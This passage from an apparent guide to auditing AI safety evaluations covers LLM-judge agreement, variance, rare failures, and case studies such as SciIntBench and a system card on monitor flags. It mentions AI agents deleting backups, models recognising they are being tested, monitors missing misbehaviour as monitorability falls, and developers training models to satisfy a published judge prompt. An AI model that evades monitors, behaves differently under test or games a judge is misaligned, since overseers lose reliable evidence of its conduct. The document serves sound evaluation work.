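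Given the variances above, the choice of what to repeat matters a good deal. The last column is for claims about the listed tasks only, so it omits the task variance.

| Design | Agent runs | Judge verdicts | Standard error | Standard error, these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | 200 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| The same, with nine judge runs per trace | 200 | 1,800 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
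| 200 tasks, three seeds | 600 | 600 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 200 tasks, three paraphrases with one seed each | 600 | 600 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 600 tasks, one run each | 600 | 600 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

Running the judge nine times barely helps, because it reduces only the smallest variance term. Three paraphrases help slightly more than three seeds for the same number of runs, because each paraphrase also gets its own seed. New tasks help most, if the evaluator can write them.

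Treating the 600 traces from the three paraphrases as independent would give a standard error of 0.012 instead of 0.017. A simple way to avoid this is to average the verdicts within each task and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

The variances in a real test may be quite different. The *V³AST-Bench* counts for Opus 4.8 imply a variance of about 0.12 between pairings and 0.03 between runs. With those values and 200 tasks, running each task four times instead of once would lower the standard error only from 0.028 to 0.026.

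The formula also assumes that each task has its own separately written paraphrases. If the evaluator applies the same change to every task, such as translating them all into Chinese, the change may shift all the results in one direction, and adding tasks won't average that out. Messing's more general formula adds a term for such shared effects and divides it only by the number of wordings.

Judge bias does not shrink with any of these repeats. The formula also leaves out the choice of judge, which can matter more than anything else. Messing analysed 141 responses from four models to safety prompts and found that differences between three judges, including their reactions to particular responses and prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. The wording of the prompt by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. (The analysis used one response per model and prompt, so it can't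 show how much new seeds would have added.)

### These tasks, or tasks like these

Whether the interval should include task variance depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of test items, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar items. The same distinction applies to an unsafe rate.

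The interval should include the task term when the 200 tasks represent many others, as when a report claims that the agent breaks rules in 10% of server maintenance jobs. Most safety claims are of this kind. The interval should omit the term when a developer wants to know whether an update made the agent worse on its usual 200 tasks, because those tasks are fixed. NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not in generalized accuracy.

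Even with the task term included, the interval applies only to tasks picked in the same way as the ones tested. If the evaluator picked 200 jobs because they looked dangerous, the interval does not describe ordinary maintenance work.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) shows how much the choice of replication unit can matter when there are few tasks. Six models attempted 11 tasks with a hidden hazard, such as putting a knife away when the only free space is a child's toy box. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1. The rate of hazardous actions was 14% when the models answered questions in chat and 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm, a rise that came mainly from three open-weight models. Alt treated the task as the unit of replication and gave an interval of 22 to 43 percentage points for the difference. Treating the 1,300 attempts as independent would have narrowed the interval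 to roughly 28 to 38 points, even though ten attempts at one task reveal a lot about that task but little about other hazards.

### When failures are rare and severe

Two agents can have the same average score even if one repeatedly behaves dangerously in a few situations and the other fails unpredictably. Suppose each agent attempts 200 tasks ten times.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 10 tasks fail every time | 100 tasks fail once each |
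| Unsafe traces | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |
| Tasks with any failure | 10 of 200 (5%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

With one run per task, both agents would show about ten failures, so the results would not distinguish them. The Princeton University researchers argue that the difference matters because developers can work on a known set of failing tasks but have no clear target when failures are unpredictable. A report should therefore give the share of tasks with at least one failure as well as the mean.

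It should also give the number of attempts, because the share can only rise as attempts increase. Across all the agents in *V³AST-Bench*, it was 46.0% with one run, 51.0% with two, 53.4% with three and 55.0% with four. To compare a test of four runs with a test of *n*, an evaluator can calculate the chance that *n* runs drawn at random from the four include a failure. For a task with *k* failures in four runs, this is:

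1 − C(4 − *k*, *n*) / C(4, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, or zero if *b* is larger than *a*. A task with one failure would count as 0.25 with one run, 0.5 with two and 0.75 with three. The judge's false alarms raise the share too, so people still need to read the flagged traces.

Taking a majority vote over the agent's runs would be a mistake, although it can help with repeated verdicts on one trace. If the agent deletes the backups in two runs out of five, the majority outcome is "safe", which hides both deletions. Severity needs to be reported separately for the same reason. The Princeton researchers recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, because an average counts a deleted database and a badly formatted reply as equal failures.

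A few clean runs are weak evidence that an agent handles a task safely. An agent that fails a task half the time has a 6% chance of four clean runs. Over a whole test, no failures in 1,000 independent runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that does a million jobs a day would fail 3,000 of them. Five runs on each of 200 tasks would be weaker evidence, because repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way.

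Plain repetition becomes impractical when failures are rarer still. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead samples from altered versions of the model that fail more often, then corrects for the alteration. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small set of queries to predict the highest failure probability in a much larger set. Forecasts from its better method were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A developer can use a forecast this rough as a warning that a serious failure is likely in deployment, but not as evidence that an agent is safe enough to release.

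## Checking published evaluations and filling in a report

To check a published safety evaluation, a reader can work backwards from its main claim to the verdicts behind it:

1. Copy out the claim, with its number and the models and tasks it covers.
2. Find out what produced the number: a judge, a program or people.
3. Find out what the judge received and how its verdicts became the number.
4. Look for agreement with human labels and for the judge's error rates on this kind of output.
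5. Look for tests of redaction, format and wording, and for judge reruns.
6. Look for model reruns and paraphrased tasks.
7. Rewrite the claim so that it goes no further than the evidence.

Sometimes the audit ends at step 2. For example, in a system card that covers Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incident disclosures. That rating is a judgement about many kinds of evidence, so there is no kappa to look for. The "slight regression" that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.1 came from an automated audit, so the remaining steps apply to it.

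When a check is missing, the reader should record why.

| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Not done | The evaluators say so, or the counts rule it out (100 tasks and 100 traces leave no room for reruns) |
| Done but not reported | The evaluators mention the check without its result, or must have the data for it |
| Not applicable | The evaluation contains nothing to check, such as tool results in a test without tools |
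| Not found | The reader can't tell which of the others is true |

A reader filling in the report will often have to write "not found", which may only mean that the information is in another document. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a public leaderboard for the FORTRESS test, names its three judges, explains their majority rule and gives an interval for most scores. It gives no figure for agreement with human raters, but it links to a paper, which a reader should check before recording the figure as missing. All three judges (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are also on the leaderboard as tested models.

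Outside groups already audit developers' documents in a similar way. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not how safe the models are.

### SciIntBench: a good audit with a flattering average

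In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) tested whether 16 models help researchers cheat. They wrote 270 scenarios in five versions each. Four ask for misconduct, such as inventing missing results, with varying openness, and the fifth is a legitimate request. GPT-5.5 was the main judge and Claude Opus 4.7 the second. The judges labelled each reply to a misconduct request "compliance" (the unsafe outcome) or "refusal". Three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000 replies, 200 for each version, and all three labelled 997 of them.

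| Version | Refusal rate | Valid verdicts, GPT-5.5 / Opus 4.7 | Agreement between judges (kappa) | All three people agree (Fleiss' kappa) | GPT-5.5 agrees with human majority (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.4% | 99.9% / 96.9% | 96.3% (0.88) | 79.5% (0.62) | 87.5% (0.62) |
| Overt | 55.5% | 99.6% / 97.2% | 96.9% (0.94) | 92.5% (0.90) | 93.0% (0.86) |
| Covert | 45.4% | 99.9% / 94.5% | 92.4% (0.85) | 77.2% (0.66) | 77.7% (0.55) |
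| Most covert | 28.3% | 98.8% / 93.0% | 96.7% (0.92) | 94.0% (0.90) | 96.5% (0.91) |
| Benign | – | 99.3% / 95.8% | 99.0% (0.82) | 98.0% (0.84) | 99.0% (0.87) |
| All | – | 99.5% / 95.5% | 96.3% (0.94) | 88.3% (0.88) | 90.8% (0.86) |

The paper's main claim, that models fail to refuse 71.7% of the most covert requests, holds up well because the judge and the human raters agreed on 96.5% of the replies to those requests. The 51 replies without a valid GPT-5.5 verdict hardly affect the rate, which would be about 71% if all of them were refusals and about 72% if none were.

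On the covert requests, however, GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human majority on 44 of 197 replies, yet it agreed with Opus 4.7 on 92.4% of replies to this version. The two judges evidently often disagreed with the human majority on the same replies, so a reader who saw only their agreement with each other would be far too confident in the 45.4%.

The people also disagreed most on the covert and most overt versions, which the researchers wrote by hand. Claude Fable 5 then rewrote these into the other two misconduct versions and made the requests more concrete, which may explain the difference. Raters can check whether the model supplied an invented table row that a user asked for, but if the user asks how to present an unfinished training run, the model's advice may be partly honest, and raters have to decide which part counts.

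The overall kappa of 0.86 quoted in the abstract overstates the agreement. The judges' overall kappa with each other, 0.94, also looks inflated, because to three decimal places it is higher than their kappa on any single version. In addition, 90.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.857 imply chance agreement of about 36%, but when two raters use two labels at similar rates, chance agreement can't fall much below 50%. The calculation probably treated the labels for benign requests as extra categories. Each kind of request had its own pair of labels, so nobody could confuse the benign labels with the misconduct ones. The extra categories therefore lower chance agreement and raise kappa even if the judging is no better. On the four misconduct versions alone, agreement is 88.7% and kappa can be no more than about 0.77.

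| Check | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | Reported | By version, with the numbers of replies |
| Judge's error rates | Done but not reported | Meguimtsop and colleagues have both sets of labels but give only agreement and kappa |
| Corrected refusal rates | Not found | |
| Effect of cutting replies short | Not found | Most models had a limit of 400 tokens, and GPT-5 had 2,500 |
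| Format and wording of the judge's prompt | Not found | The paper prints the prompts in full |
| Judge reruns | Not found | |
| Model reruns | Not done | 16 models × 1,350 prompts = 21,600 replies, the total in the paper |
| Equivalent paraphrases | Not found | The versions deliberately differ in how openly they ask |
| Removal of tool results | Not applicable | The models had no tools |

The missing error rates matter most for the covert version. The published figures don't show whether the judge's refusal rate there is too high or too low. If the judge labeled 30 of the 44 disputed responses as refusals where people labeled them as compliance, and the other 14 the reverse, its refusal rate would be 8 points too high. With the numbers swapped, it would be 8 points too low.

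The token limit could also affect comparisons between models. Gemini models used much of their 400 tokens on reasoning, which cut some replies short. The researchers therefore had these models begin with a label saying whether they would proceed, and told the judge to rely mainly on that label when a reply was very short. The verdicts on those replies therefore measure what the model said it would do rather than what it did.

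### Three judges who rarely agree

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a small change to a model's weights meant to restore refusals lost in fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Three judges (Qwen3.5-27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) labelled each response, and the majority label counted.

The three judges all agreed on 22.4% of the 275,966 responses. Qwen and Llama agreed on 53.5%, Llama and Gemma on 49.0%, and Qwen and Gemma on 36.2%. If each judge had chosen between two labels by flipping a fair coin, all three would agree 25% of the time and each pair 50% of the time.

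These four figures reveal more than they seem to. A unanimous response adds to the agreement of all three pairs, and a two-to-one split adds to the agreement of one. If all four figures come from the same responses, they imply roughly this breakdown:

| Votes | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 22% |
| Gemma outvoted | 31% |
| Qwen outvoted | 27% |
| Llama outvoted | 14% |
| No two agree | 6% |

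With two possible labels, at least two of three valid votes must match, so the last row probably consists of responses with at least one unusable vote. Under the rules, a single remaining vote decides the label and the largest judge breaks ties, so the "majority" label can depend on one model's vote.

Even a real two-to-one majority is weak evidence here, because three judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority, however inaccurate they are. On about 27% of responses, the two smaller models outvoted the largest. The majority label on those responses isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't reflect a consensus.

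Han and Takahashi also recalculated the main result with each judge alone. The table gives the gain in the safety score from the change, in percentage points.

| Group of models | Majority | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +0.3 | −3.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +1.2 | +7.0 | +4.3 |

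*The single-judge figures leave out three models from the first two groups.*

The gain is positive with every judge only in the last group. In the first, there is no gain with two of the three judges. Han and Takahashi conclude that the majority is the safer choice and that the sizes of the gains are only "directional". The first conclusion doesn't follow from the table, which shows that the judges conflict but not which of them is right. Human labels could show that, but Han and Takahashi state that they have none, so the entry for agreement with human raters is clearly "not done".

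As an outside check, another AI model labeled 240 responses from each of four tests. It agreed with the majority of the three judges on 95% of multiple-choice answers and 79% of responses to HarmBench's harmful requests, but on only 52.5% of responses about cyberattacks. It agreed on only 11 of the 28 cyberattack responses where the judges were unanimous.

Part of the problem may be that, on most of the safety and cyber tests, the template left out the user's request and the prompt told the judges to read only the model's response. The HarmBench template included the request. Without it, a judge can't tell whether a harmless-looking paragraph about clustering algorithms evades the question or gives exactly the help the user wanted. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so only a paired run with and without the request could show how much the omission matters.

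Han and Takahashi's disclosure is much better than usual, but it makes their evaluation look worse than many that disclose nothing. A reader comparing papers should treat an empty entry as unknown and never assume it is better than 22%.

### Reruns that only test the average

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran the judge in *MTMCS-Bench*, a test of conversations about images in which a harmful purpose emerges over several turns. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored each unsafe conversation from 1 to 5 for how well the tested model recognised and handled the danger. The researchers repeated the scoring three times on the same outputs from five models, in two kinds of conversation. The ten average safety scores had standard deviations between 0.004 and 0.066, and seven were below 0.02.

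Those numbers are small, but they describe averages. If an average covers 3,000 conversations and each score varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of one full point, the average would still have a standard deviation of only about 1/√3,000, or 0.018. The reruns therefore support comparisons between average scores but don't show that individual verdicts are stable. Liu and colleagues have three scores for every output, so they could publish the share of outputs whose score changed, but they don't report it.

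The comparison with human raters has the same weakness. On a sample of 50 outputs, GPT-4.1's average safety score in one kind of conversation was 2.77 from the judge and 2.81 from people. The averages would be just as close if the judge had given 1 and 5 to two replies that people scored 5 and 1.

Readers also can't turn these scores into an unsafe rate, because the rubric gives a 1 or 2 both to replies that advance the harmful goal and to blanket refusals without a good reason. A low average could therefore come from a model that gives harmful replies or from one that refuses too often.

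### Half as many flags in a system card

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The claim is about flags. To infer how the models behave, a reader needs to know what raised the flags, how many there were, how many of them people confirmed, and how often the same method misses serious misbehaviour by each model. The large number of tasks doesn't replace any of this information.

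False alarms could make the improvement look too small. Suppose Sol had 200 flags and Astra 100, and each total included 54 false alarms, one per thousand tasks. Real detections would have fallen by more than two thirds, from 146 to 46, while flags fell by only half.

Misses could make the fall look too large. OpenAI writes in the system card that Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to Sol's, which means that a monitor has more trouble detecting Astra's misbehaviour. To use invented rates, if there were no false alarms and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that serious misbehaviour had fallen by one third. If the monitor caught only 40% of Astra's, there would be no fall at all. The drop in monitorability may be too small to matter or may not affect this simulation, but a reader should look for separate detection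 rates for the two models before repeating the claim as "half as much misbehaviour".

The card's alignment section is the next part to read, because OpenAI explains there how its tests relate to training and how far evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) limits the results. The flag count alone supports only the claim that this monitoring method flagged Astra about half as often as Sol on these simulated tasks.

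### A completed report

A full report for the running example fits on about one page. The 1,000 traces come from 1,000 different tasks, and the 250 calibration traces come from an earlier version of the agent.

| Item | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour tested | Actions that the operator forbade or did not authorise, including failed attempts |
| Test | 1,000 server maintenance tasks, one run each |
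| Judge | Dated model version; temperature 0; one verdict per trace; full prompt and rubric in an appendix |
| Judge's input | Agent's reasoning removed; long tool results cut, affecting 31 traces |
| Raw result | 60 of 1,000 flagged (6.0%); no invalid verdicts after retries |
| Human raters | Three per calibration trace, reading full traces; unanimous on 220 of 250 |
| Calibration counts | 40 of 50 unsafe traces flagged; 190 of 200 safe traces passed |
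| Error rates | Sensitivity 80% (67% to 89%); specificity 95% (91% to 97%) |
| Weakest group | Long traces: 12 of 20 unsafe ones flagged (60%; 39% to 78%) |
| Corrected rate | 1.3% (0 to 5.5%), if the old error rates still hold |
| Human review of test traces | 11 of 60 flagged and 1 of 235 randomly chosen passed traces were unsafe; estimated total 15 (12 to 30) |
| Redaction test, 200 traces | Removing the reasoning changed 18 verdicts, 14 of them from unsafe to safe; a plain rerun changed 6 |
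| Judge wording | 4.3% to 7.7% flagged across four equivalent versions |
| Judge reruns, five verdicts each | Verdict changed on 5 of 200 random traces and 22 of 40 borderline ones |
| Second judge | Passed 21 of 60 flagged traces; flagged 6 of 200 passed ones |
| New seeds | Not done |
| Paraphrased tasks | Not done |
| Comparison with another model | Not applicable; the report makes no such claim |

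*Every figure in this table is hypothetical.*

The most useful figure is in the row on human review. It doesn't depend on the old calibration traces, and its range is much narrower than the corrected rate's. The review also provides a check on the judge, because the weighted labels give a specificity of 95%, the same as before.

The hypothetical report supports this claim:

> The agent attempted each of these 1,000 tasks once and acted unsafely in an estimated 15 of them. The human labels are compatible with a count of 12 to 30.

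It does not support this one:

> The agent acts unsafely in fewer than 3% of the jobs it does.

The second claim covers work outside the test, but nobody has shown that the 1,000 tasks resemble that work. It also covers repeated runs and other wordings, which the evaluator did not try.

### What to do first on a limited budget

The following two tiers are a proposal, not an established standard. The minimum tier suits exploratory work, where a wrong answer sets a team back a few days.

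| Minimum for exploratory use | Reason |
|---|---|
| Judge's version, settings, prompt and rubric, and a list of what its input leaves out | The evaluator already has these, and the verdicts mean little without them |
| Numbers of traces, flags and invalid verdicts | Readers can recalculate the rate under other assumptions |
| Human labels for every flagged trace and 100 random passed ones | When unsafe behaviour is rare, most flags may be false; the passed traces give a rough limit on misses |
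| One rerun of the judge on the same traces | It is cheap and can expose a forgotten temperature setting |

If there are too many flags to read, a random sample is enough. Even if none of the 100 passed traces is found to be unsafe, up to about 3% of all passed traces could still be unsafe, so this tier can reveal a bad judge but can't establish that an agent is safe.

When a result bears on a release, the evaluator should add the following checks, starting from the top.

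| Addition for a release decision | Reason |
|---|---|
| At least 200 safe and 50 unsafe traces with three raters each, and fresh labels for every model in a comparison | A difference in the judge's error rates can reverse the comparison |
| A paired redaction test for anything missing from the judge's input | More votes or a better judge can't restore missing evidence |
| More tasks, then paraphrases and new seeds | The release decision concerns future behaviour, not one set of traces |
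| Three equivalent wordings of the judge's instructions | An arbitrary choice of words may decide whether the model meets a limit |
| Repeated verdicts and a second judge | They find unstable cases for people to read |

Checks for consistent errors come before checks for random ones, because a larger test won't average out a consistent error. An evaluator with an unusual problem should change the order. For example, if a single flag can fail a model, the check on repeated verdicts should come near the top.

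The usual objection to these checks is their cost, most of which comes from human reading. Suppose that reading a trace takes ten minutes, a rater earns $60 an hour, a verdict costs 5 cents and an agent run costs $2. In the running example, the minimum needs 160 human readings and 1,000 extra verdicts, for about $1,650. The second tier adds about 885 readings ($8,850), 6,700 verdicts ($335) and 400 agent runs on reworded tasks ($800). The redaction, wording and rerun tests together make up about 3% of that addition, so skipping them saves very little. Human reading is hard to justify for every experiment, but $10,000 is small compared with the cost of releasing a frontier model or wrongly delaying one.

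Raters with rare expertise may cost several times as much, and some evaluators can't find enough of them. Evaluators can then use fewer labels and publish the wider interval that results.

The other objection is that a full report would reveal hazardous details. This risk can justify showing some prompts and traces only to a trusted third party, but it doesn't justify withholding a two-by-two table, a flip rate or the number of invalid verdicts, which don't help an attacker. Han and Takahashi worry that others could reverse their weight change to weaken a model's refusals, so they plan a staged release of the files. They also paraphrase harmful prompts in their examples. They still published their rubrics, their judges' poor agreement and the results that changed sign.

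If an evaluator publishes the judge's prompt, a developer could train a model to satisfy that prompt without behaving better. An evaluator worried about this can publish the judge's error rates now and keep the prompt's exact wording private until the test is retired.
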